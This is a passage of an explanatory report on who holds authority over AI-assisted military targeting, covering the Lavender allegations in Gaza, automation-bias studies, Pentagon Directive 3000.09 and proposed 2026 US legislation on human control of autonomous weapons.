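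In a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), however, the military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military could attack. But officers can use a database to rank people, so this description does not establish how they used the results.

### From a name to a bomb

Abraham's sources described a short chain of people behind each strike. An intelligence officer reviewed each name Lavender marked and accepted or rejected it. Officers entered accepted names into a tracking program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a suspect came home. They compared the expected number of civilian deaths with the current limit, someone authorised the strike, and an aircraft bombed the house. The table compares the main allegations with the military's replies.

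| Step | What unnamed officers alleged | What the military replied |
|---|---|---|
| Listing suspects | Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as likely militants | It uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one |
| Reviewing a name | An officer spent about 20 seconds, mostly to confirm that the target was male | Analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions and the military's own rules |
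| Accepting errors | Commanders accepted that about 10 percent of the names were wrong | The same denial that AI identifies militants, and the same duty to check |
| Limiting civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders | Each strike needs its own assessment, and the military does not attack if the expected harm is excessive |

The denial in the first row comes from a 3 April 2024 statement that The Washington Times (2024) reported. The Conversation quotes the reply about independent checks. The reply on civilian deaths is in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

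The 10 percent figure comes from a check that, according to Abraham, intelligence staff made about two weeks into the war. They reviewed a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. Commanders then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the underlying intelligence. If the 10 percent error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The true number could be higher or lower, because the sample was small, the list kept changing, and the result depended on whom the checkers counted as a militant. The military also did not attack everyone on the list.

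Checking a target's sex would catch few of these mistakes. The officers reasoned that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's voice on the phone meant the program had picked the wrong person. The check could not reveal that a man was a police officer, shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone.

The two accounts may differ partly because the military described what its rules require of analysts, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. Both could be true if the rules required careful checks and commanders did not enforce them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that outsiders cannot fully verify such claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. It still concludes that the evidence suggests the military used AI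 in a way that favoured speed over accuracy.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin dispute the 20-second figure in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), where they write that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite a Washington Post investigation from December 2024 and attribute the way the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. A footnote based on one newspaper article cannot outweigh six first-hand accounts, but on their account the important decision was made further up the chain of command.

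### The people who set the thresholds

Commanders set three thresholds for whole classes of targets: the score above which a person counted as a militant, the error rate they would tolerate, and the number of civilians a strike was allowed to kill. One of Abraham's sources said the number of suspects changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the program also marked police officers and civil defence workers.

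A hypothetical example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a program with a high threshold marks 8,000 people, of whom 7,600 are militants and 400 are not. Commanders then lower the threshold, and the program marks 12,000 people, of whom 9,000 are militants and 3,000 are not. Of the 4,000 added names, 2,600, or 65 percent, are wrong. Even with time to investigate every name he reviews, an officer who checks 200 from the longer list should find only about 50 errors, compared with the 2,600 that the commanders added by lowering the threshold.

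The limits on civilian deaths also covered whole classes of targets. An officer told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", his unit could strike every target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths. A security official who had worked on earlier operations said that in his time, a strike on a home with that rating was approved only if a senior Hamas commander lived there.

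A numerical limit can restrain officers if each strike below it still needs its own justification. The officer described the directive as permission for everything below the limit, whereas the military says it assesses every strike individually. The difference matters legally because the rule of proportionality requires weighing the civilian harm expected from an attack against the military advantage of that same attack. Killing five civilians to reach a brigade commander is therefore a different decision from killing five to reach a guard. Limits that rise with rank account for this only roughly, since two men of the same rank may differ greatly in importance.

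The officer reviewing a name could still veto that strike. But Abraham's sources said their superiors expected them to treat Lavender's results almost as an order. An officer who thought the threshold was too low could reject names one by one but could not raise the threshold. Much of the engagement authority had therefore moved to whoever set the thresholds, even though someone else gave the final approval.

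People lower in the chain of command made some important decisions. One source told Abraham that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. He later thought that more senior people should have made such a serious decision. Adding a name to the tracker made that person's home a likely target, even though the step resembles activating a sensor.

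### Whether people check a machine's advice

The officer's review protects civilians only if he is willing and able to overrule the program. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people respond to a machine's advice. Automation bias means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, means rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

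Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the wing and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI program then offered an identification, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could keep or change their answer. They read that the adviser either had finished extensive testing or was still in testing.

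Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, people who knew the least about AI had a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance peaked at 25 percent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, the figures include changes from wrong to right, so they measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often it misled them.

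The 2026 study repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9 percent. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated rates of about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. This suggests that the cadets' advantage did not come only from being better at identifying aircraft.

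The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but this figure probably includes rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had nothing to change. The cadets' figure is based on 516 rounds, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). If rounds of agreement were included, the real rate of algorithm aversion was much lower.

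Neither experiment reproduces the conditions of real targeting. The cadets were students earning a small course bonus, and their mistakes killed no one. They also had a picture of the aircraft, so they could check the advice themselves in the easier rounds. An officer who sees only a name and a score has no comparable way to check. The advice in the experiments was also often wrong. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more such errors when a machine is consistently accurate, so a program that is right nine times out of ten might get less scrutiny than the one the cadets used.

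The participants were also free to ignore the advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that if official procedures tell soldiers to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders, not the operator's psychology. The order Abraham's sources described, to adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind them, would be such a procedure. Training officers to be more sceptical would help little if they had no time or permission to act on their doubts.

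Some soldiers defended their reliance on the software. One, quoted in the London Review of Books, trusted "a statistical mechanism" more and said the machine had done its work coldly. In Abraham's fuller account, he was comparing it with soldiers who had just lost friends. His argument is reasonable, because grief and anger can distort judgment of who is a militant. But people chose the training data and thresholds during the same war, so their emotions could still affect the results.

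### Refusal inside an intelligence unit

Intelligence staff can also refuse to participate long before anyone proposes a target. In September 2014, 43 reservists from Unit 8200 told Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and the heads of the military in a letter that they would no longer take part in actions against Palestinians in the occupied territories. They objected to surveillance of people with no connection to violence, and said that the military used private information, such as a person's sexual orientation or medical needs, to pressure people into becoming informers.

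The military replied that it had no record of the violations the 43 reservists described, and criticised them for going to the press before going to their commanders. Other reservists from the unit signed a letter condemning the refusal. The military later dismissed the 43 from reserve duty.

The signatories were in a weaker legal position than the officers at Kafr Qasim. An order to listen to a phone call is rarely obviously illegal, and the listener may never learn what others do with the recording. Their refusal was more like that of Florian Pfaff, the German major who would not work on military software, although the German constitution protected Pfaff's freedom of conscience. Suppliers can also refuse, as Microsoft did when it withdrew some services from Unit 8200 in 2025.

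Forty-three people could not end the surveillance by themselves, and automation leaves fewer people who can refuse. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that used more than 2,000.

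## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, sets out who must agree before the US armed forces develop or use a weapon that selects its own targets. It covers in detail which officials in Washington approve a design, but has much less on who may switch the weapon on or off once a unit has it.

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023) reports that the core stayed the same and that the department was responding to new technology, its own reorganisation and a changed security environment. The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, described a weapon that acts without further intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human", but its glossary defines an operator as a person,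 so software cannot take that role.

### Three approvals before development and three before use

An autonomous weapon needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding, unless it falls into an exempt category. The first approval must come from the under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three officials can block the weapon at either stage. Their approval makes the weapon available but is not an order to activate it.

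Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use. The Department of Defense includes prototypes in this definition, so a unit cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental and taking it into a real operation.

| Subject | What the officials verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | The weapon, training and doctrine have been shown to allow it |
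| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Failures | The design keeps their probability and consequences low | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in use, data and surroundings |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's AI principles | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
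| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials also verify that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator.

An approved weapon goes through both reviews again if, after a software change, its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for a substantial difference. A service that is unsure whether a weapon needs review can ask a working group of Pentagon officials, but the group advises only on request.

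The check on AI principles may be weaker in practice than on paper. In the government audit of ten military AI projects that KJZZ covered, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. The division that helps teach staff about those tenets could hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026. The audit also covered tools that are not weapons, so it does not show that a flawed weapon passed senior review.

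### What is exempt

Four kinds of weapon can skip the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that nobody intends to use in an autonomous mode.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. They may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel.
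- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer that disables a drone.

Exempt weapons still need legal review, testing and approval through the normal purchasing process. The exemption for defensive weapons makes sense because a crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, and an interceptor protecting a ship usually does less damage if it fires in error than a weapon searching for targets over a city. But Patriot in automatic mode was also a supervised defensive weapon. The directive takes its definition of materiel from a Pentagon dictionary and leaves unclear whether an aircraft with people aboard counts as materiel.

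### A ship's gun and a loitering munition

Suppose the Navy proposed the close-in gun from the Vincennes today. In automatic mode it can find and fire at incoming missiles without further input, so it is an autonomous weapon. The crew can stop it with "hold fire", which makes it operator-supervised. It shoots at missiles to protect a crewed ship from an attack that leaves little time to react. The gun therefore falls under the second exemption and needs no senior review.

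The exemption depends on how the Navy uses the gun. It would not apply if an admiral used the gun to pick out and sink small boats near an enemy port, because the gun would no longer be defending the ship. Combatant commanders, who run US operations in a region or a specialised field, must make sure nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon for such a purpose without senior approval. An officer authorised to activate the gun cannot use that authority to give it a new mission.

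The loitering munition from the first section, which the major activated to search a ten-kilometre square for one type of radar, would need senior approval. It is an offensive weapon, and a type of radar is too broad to count as a specific target group that an operator has selected. The three officials would have to examine whether the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They might find that it can detect a radar's signal but not the hospital next to it, and approve it only for areas with few civilians. Commanders would then have to respect that limit.

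If the Army bought the same munition only to attack radars that an operator had already selected, the munition would count as semi-autonomous and would not need the review. A later decision to let it search for targets on its own would therefore matter as much as a change to its hardware.

### Waivers and secrecy

In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any one of the four officials who take part in the reviews. Without a waiver, the review requires three approvals at each stage. The directive does not bar an official from requesting a waiver after a colleague has refused approval.

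A waiver lifts only the approvals and the checks that go with them. Other parts of the directive still require testing, a legal review and a design that allows for human judgment. However, the directive does not define urgent military need, set an expiry date for waivers or require anyone to tell Congress about them.

Congress has added some reporting duties. The defence act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, and the act for 2025 requires periodic reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The Institute for Law & AI notes that drafts of the 2027 act also contain provisions on autonomous weapons policy.

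The public cannot tell how often the Pentagon has used the review or the waiver. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reports that no part of the department had triggered the full review before the 2023 reissue. It cites Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, who also co-authored the automation bias experiments. This could mean nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or the services had treated every candidate as exempt.

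Officials later became less open. The Pentagon made a clear statement in 2019, but at a later briefing for campaigners against autonomous weapons, officials declined to discuss specific weapons, according to Breaking Defense. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported the same silence months after the directive was reissued. Secrecy about a new weapon can be justified, because an enemy who knows how it selects targets can try to fool it. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the three officials have ever rejected a weapon.

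### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The rule does not require a person to approve each shot. No autonomous weapon could meet that requirement, and the directive sets out how to get such weapons approved.

People can instead exercise judgment earlier, when they plan an attack, choose the weapon and set its limits. The Congressional Research Service said in March 2026 that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

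The word "appropriate" lets the Pentagon apply one rule to very different weapons. A crew defending a ship against twenty missiles cannot consider each one for as long as an officer planning an attack on a building. But the directive sets no minimum level of human judgment. The major's munition had two hours to search 100 square kilometres. If her single decision instead gave it 48 hours and 10,000 square kilometres, she would know much less about what it might meet. The directive would require the munition to stay within those limits, but it doesn't state when limits become too wide for her to exercise meaningful judgment.

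A Pentagon official quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the directive as stricter than it is, saying that under it "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive's rules do not use the phrase "in the loop", and they also allow weapons that an operator only supervises. The official may have meant only that a person is involved at some point.

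Military planners expect that involvement to shrink. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine's chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require fully autonomous systems. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not provide them. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict the chapter's account of what may follow.

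### Switching a weapon on and off

The directive requires designers to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating a weapon's functions, along with understandable controls and feedback on the weapon's status. Its rules on activation name no rank, so whether a general, a captain or a sergeant may order activation depends on rules of engagement and unit orders.

There are good reasons to let commanders decide who activates a weapon, because the directive covers both a ship's gun that may need to fire within seconds and a munition that searches for hours. The risk is that a unit treats activation as a technical step and assigns it to a junior soldier, even though it may be the last human decision before the weapon fires. In 2003, the order to ready Patriot missile launchers was in effect that last decision.

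The directive also does not specify whether an operator has the authority to switch a weapon off against a commander's wishes. It does require an operator-supervised weapon to give its operator the ability to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Suppose a commander orders a battery to stay in automatic mode during a missile attack. The operator suspects that the missiles on his screen are false tracks and switches to manual. This may save a friendly aircraft if he is right, but it may let a missile through and kill people on the base if he is wrong. The commander's order was probably lawful, so the operator could face a charge of disobedience in either case. He could point out that the directive tells operators to use weapons with appropriate care, but this general duty may not protect him. Clear authority to stop automatic fire would have to come from his unit's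 orders.

Australia's military partners have three different policy formulas on AI targeting, including the American one, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, JSP 936, requires the ministry's main organisations to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The American directive also assigns duties to named offices, but it creates no equivalent post. The British post makes it easier to find the person answerable for an organisation's use of AI, but that person may not be the one who activated a particular weapon, so British units also need separate orders on activation.

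### Software outside the weapon

The directive covers software inside a weapon, such as the program that classified the Tornado as a missile. It does not apply to systems that are not weapons, unarmed vehicles or cyber capabilities. A US program like Lavender, which listed suspected militants, would therefore probably not need senior review, even if officers approved almost every name it proposed. The directive also excludes unarmed drones that find targets for weapons, so it has no rule on who may activate them.

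Because of this boundary, the three officials don't have to review every map, database and camera the military buys, but a decisive error can fall outside their review. If a separate program labels a bus as a missile launcher and an operator accepts the label, a semi-autonomous missile working as designed can hit the bus.

### The update ordered in June 2026

No updated directive had appeared in news coverage by early December, three months after the deadline set by the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The Pentagon may have issued one without publicity, as it did with the April targeting doctrine, but the 2023 edition remains the latest known version.

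President Trump's order also requires an annual review of the directive. The update must ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the succession of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". This definition excludes software from the chain, but it does not identify which person in the chain may activate a weapon.

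The proposals for the new text address different problems. Just Security recommends tighter definitions, which would help with borderline cases. CSIS would widen the definition to include targeting software and wants doctrine and training to follow. The wider definition would cover programs the directive now leaves out, but it could also overload the three officials with reviews. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argues that definitions are not enough and that developers should build human control into the systems. Built-in controls could enforce a rule on who may activate a weapon, but only after someone had written that rule.

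Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) was more worried about what the update might remove. In a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, he warned that faster fielding and shorter testing could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He argued that the United States could also lose its bases or overflight rights in an allied country after such an incident, which gives enemies a reason to cause one by manipulating weapons the Pentagon has fielded too hastily. He also asked how the update would prevent friendly fire caused by recommendations from decision-support systems, which the 2023 text does not cover.

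Supporters of faster approval reply that delay can also kill people, because a base that waits months for a counter-drone weapon has to face attacks without it. In his September memo on those weapons, Hegseth tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use. ExecutiveGov reports that the memo also sets a ten-day target for legal reviews, allows interim approvals when tests suggest low or manageable risk, and bars a service from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. Some details may have changed, because Hegseth issued a corrected copy of his counter-drone guidance in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

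Many counter-drone weapons are defensive and would be exempt from senior review anyway, so the memo is limited evidence of the Pentagon's plans for offensive autonomous weapons. Reusing another service's test results is sensible if the weapon and its surroundings are the same, but riskier if a system tested in an empty desert is used at a base beside a civilian airport.

The update may also have to cover a new organisation. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Pentagon's plan for a command that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs and start work by October 2027. Hegseth wants it to have some of the powers of a military service. The 2023 directive requires the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies to submit weapons for senior review.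 Unless the update adds the new command's chief to that list, it will be unclear whether he has to submit the weapons his command develops.

Congress may settle some of these questions itself. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons. Those rules would bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own directive, which it can rewrite.

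## The 2026 bills in Congress on human authority over weapons

In 2026 several members of Congress tried to write rules on human control over weapons into law, so that only Congress could remove them. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, in the Senate on 8 June. The bill identifies the officer who would hold authority over a weapon.

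The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to propose, rank or engage targets. Much of it follows the directive, including reviews by the same senior officials before development and before fielding, but it has no waiver for urgent military need and is stricter about semi-autonomous weapons. Under the directive, a drone that can select its own targets can skip senior review if the military intends to use it only with an operator's approval. The bill would require review of that drone, because it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon is incapable of acting autonomously.

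The bill's definition of an autonomous weapon may be too broad because it uses "or" where the directive uses "and". The directive covers weapons that can select "and" engage targets by themselves, while the bill's definition reads "identify, select, or engage". When a pilot fires a homing missile at an enemy jet, the pilot has selected the target, but the missile engages it without further help. If the missile uses AI, it seems to count as autonomous under the bill's wording and would need the same review as a munition that searches for targets on its own.

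### The designated commander

Schiff's bill would give control to a "designated commander", the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with "operational or administrative command authority" over the weapon. The defense secretary would have to identify this officer as accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements", however much AI contributed. The officer would also have to exercise "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force".

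In US forces, the highest-ranking officer with operational command is usually a combatant commander, a four-star general or admiral who often runs operations across a region. For the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003, that officer would have been the head of Central Command, not the lieutenant at the console or the battalion commander.

It makes sense to hold someone so senior accountable because a general who answered for a whole class of engagements would have more reason to ask how often the software was wrong, and more power to do something about it. After a Patriot killed Nathan White, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the battalion's tactical director, who had not designed the automatic mode or decided how long to train the crews. Senator Adam Schiff wants people in the chain of command to "exercise responsibility for the use of any lethal technology" (Office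 of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026).

The same general must also control the use of force, which is difficult. If 60 units under his command each had five engagements a day with AI-equipped weapons, and he spent three minutes on each engagement, he would need 60 × 5 × 3 = 900 minutes, or 15 hours a day. Engagements also tend to come in bursts. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide, probably less than they would have needed to reach such a general and describe what was on the screen.

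The phrase "class of engagements" could allow the general to exercise his judgment in advance by deciding when batteries may use automatic mode and what they may shoot at, much as a captain does when he approves an Aegis doctrine statement. This would be workable, but he would decide without knowing anything about the particular aircraft. His "ultimate" control over the shot would then mean little more than the "appropriate levels of human judgment" that the directive already requires.

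The bill also calls for rules that make the chain of command for AI weapons mirror the one for other weapons. In air defence, commanders can delegate engagement authority as far down as the leader of a small missile team. A lieutenant could therefore hold engagement authority under one clause while another clause gives ultimate control to a general, and the bill has no clause on delegation to reconcile the two. The bill would work better if it named both the senior officer who sets the limits and is accountable for them, and the officer who holds engagement authority at the time of the attack.

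Schiff's bill makes an exception for weapons that have too little time for a human to authorise each shot. The exception covers systems used only against incoming munitions, such as rockets and missiles, and applies only if death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Patriot might fail both conditions, because it can also shoot at aircraft and it killed three friendly airmen in 2003. If it did, a general would have to exercise ultimate control over engagements that happen too fast for him to authorise each shot.

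The exception also lists "unmanned aircraft systems", but it is unclear whether this means defences against drones or the drones themselves. The heading refers to defensive systems, which suggests defences against drones, but the grammar favours the drones themselves. Any weapon that qualifies for the exception would also be exempt from the bill's rules on limits, shutdown and records. That goes too far, since a system that fires too quickly for human approval can still record what it did.

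### Limits on area, time and targets

Under the bill, designers must build in limits on a weapon's targets, area, hours and actions, and the weapon may not widen them "without explicit human authorization". The major's loitering munition in the earlier example could not follow a signal out of its ten-kilometre square or attack a different type of radar unless a person explicitly authorized it.

The designated commander would have to personally review any material increase in the area or the range of targets. The bill doesn't list extra time as a change that needs this review, so it seems that a more junior person could let the munition search for four hours instead of two, even though the major's knowledge of the area gets older with every hour. The bill also sets no maximum for any of these limits, so a commander could lawfully start with a very large area.

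The bill requires a weapon that can't finish an engagement within its limits to stop until the operator and commander have assessed what went wrong and recommended changes. This suits a drone still on the ground, but a munition already in the air may run out of fuel before they finish the assessment. The bill does not specify whether the munition should return, land or destroy itself.

One clause in this part is badly drafted. It requires the designated commander's review before a system takes "actions contravening applicable law". Taken literally, this implies that the commander could approve an unlawful attack after reviewing it. Another section forbids any use of AI that violates the law of armed conflict, so the clause should not have that effect, but an engineer would find it very hard to turn into a specification.

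### Switching off and keeping records

The bill requires clear procedures for trained operators to "activate, terminate, and disable all weapon system functions". This wording is close to the directive's, but the bill also requires the weapon to report in near-real time whether its data are good enough to rely on. Such a warning could have helped the Patriot crew in 2003, whose battery had no codes loaded for the second friend-or-foe check.

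Like the directive, the bill does not give the operator authority to use the off switch against a commander's orders. It allows but does not require testers to examine whether operators have enough time to judge a recommendation and can reject it.

Its whistleblower section may be more useful to operators. People who use military AI could report safety concerns to oversight officials, anonymously when appropriate. An operator could then report a program's error rate without having to refuse an order.

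Each system would also have to record "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions", including the designated commander's, in enough detail for a later review. Investigators of the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns lacked some of this information. But the "decision logic" may be hard to record. An image classifier can store the picture, the label and a confidence score, but these do not explain why it labeled a bus a missile launcher.

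The penalty for failing to comply is severe but inconsistent. Within 180 days of the law taking effect, the secretary would have to review every covered weapon in use and immediately stop using any he could not certify. Yet he would also have to send Congress a plan that includes any justification for the weapon's "continued use" while engineers fix it.

### When jamming cuts the link

Ukrainian and Russian forces jam each other's drones, so both sides want drones that can finish an attack without a radio link. The pilot of a typical small attack drone steers by watching its video, but jamming or low ground may cut the signal near the target. Terminal guidance lets the pilot mark a target, such as a truck, on the screen before that happens. Software on board then tracks the truck's image and steers into it, so the pilot still selects the target and the software only completes the attack.

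Schiff's bill would count this as semi-autonomous, provided that an operator keeps control over selecting targets. If the communications link to any uncrewed weapon is degraded or lost, the bill would bar the weapon from selecting and engaging targets that an authorised operator has not "previously selected". The table applies this rule to five invented cases.

| Before the link fails | After the link fails | Under the bill |
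|---|---|---|
| The pilot marks a truck | The drone hits that truck | Allowed |
| The pilot marks a truck, which then drives out of view | The drone finds a similar truck and hits it | Forbidden |
| A commander selects a particular column of ten tanks | The drone picks one tank from the column | Allowed, because the column is a specific target group |
| An operator orders an attack on any tank in a given area | The drone finds a tank and hits it | Unclear |
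| Nobody selects a target | The drone finds one by itself | Forbidden |

The fourth case is unclear because the rule mentions "general classes or specific types of targets" that nobody has previously selected. This implies an operator could select a whole class, such as tanks, before launch. A drone that then chose a particular tank itself would comply. If Schiff meant to prevent that, the rule should allow only individual targets and specific groups.

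The second case is legally simple but technically difficult, because software that tracks a shape in video may not detect that it has switched from one truck to another.

The rule also sets no limit on the time between selection and impact. If a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour loses its link 500 metres from the truck, it arrives 18 seconds later, and the truck will probably still be a valid target. If it loses the link 20 kilometres away, it takes 12 minutes to arrive, during which an ambulance could pull up or the soldiers could surrender. The bill would allow both attacks, even though the operator could no longer call the drone back in either case.

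A stricter rule could require every drone to break off its attack when it loses its link, but then an enemy could stop them all with a jammer. Letting a drone finish an attack on a target that a person chose is a reasonable compromise, especially if the law also limits how long that choice remains valid. The threat of jamming also gives armies a reason to go further and let drones choose their own targets.

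This does not yet appear to be normal practice in Ukraine, where a commander typically still decides whether to attack, according to the CSIS analysis cited in the first section. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at CSIS, said around the end of November 2026 that technology that lets drones operate with little or no human intervention still falls short of its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*. Her remark is a general assessment and doesn't rule out that some drones already choose targets in limited conditions.

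### The defence bills and a House proposal on target lists

The Arms Control Association reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill largely followed a bill from Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, rather than Schiff's, and added substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The Republican majority accepted the language into the draft, so writing such rules into law had some support in both parties.

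According to PolicyRisk's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an apparently machine-written summary, the Senate committee's bill would require rules on testing, verification and human oversight before the Pentagon prototypes, develops or fields AI in weapons. These rules would apply earlier than the directive's senior review, which begins only at formal development. The summary also lists a ban on using AI to decide a nuclear launch.

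The Senate ban would be firmer than the existing Section 1638, which states a policy but prohibits nothing. As summarized, though, the ban covers only the launch decision. Schiff's bill would forbid using AI to remove a human from actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, including decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It would therefore protect a job like Stanislav Petrov's, interpreting satellite data, which the Senate ban would apparently let software do alone. The ban's exact scope depends on its wording and can't be determined from a summary.

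The House committee approved its own defence bill on 4 June by 44 votes to 12. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes the bill's program to track and fix AI failures across the Pentagon, including in operations. The bill would also create a framework to deploy AI models faster. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems* reports that the House version orders updates to policy on AI and autonomous weapons. Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026) interprets both chambers' bills as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

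A separate House bill, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, directly addresses the output of decision-support systems. Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Tom Barrett introduced it on 17 July. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Missile defence would be exempt.

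This would fill a gap in Schiff's bill, which excludes software that is not part of a weapon and systems that only identify potential targets. His rules on weapons would probably not cover a program like Lavender, which marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Under the House bill, US commanders would have to check each name such a program produced before a strike. At the alleged 20 seconds a name, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. If each check took half an hour, the list would take 18,500 hours, or 18.5 days for 100 analysts working ten hours a day, which would slow a campaign but not make it impossible.

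The bill's effect would depend largely on what counts as verifying a target. An officer who listens to a phone call to confirm that a suspect is male has used a non-AI source but learned almost nothing about whether he is a militant. The rule on lethal force is also looser than the bill's title suggests. Axios quotes it as requiring "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop", so an operator with only a veto would seem to satisfy it.

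None of these provisions had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *US SB4784* records that a Senate vote to begin work on its defence bill failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against. According to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a joint version after Thanksgiving. It is too early to tell which provisions will survive. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, which could help Schiff if he reintroduces his bill, although the president could veto it.

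### The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command

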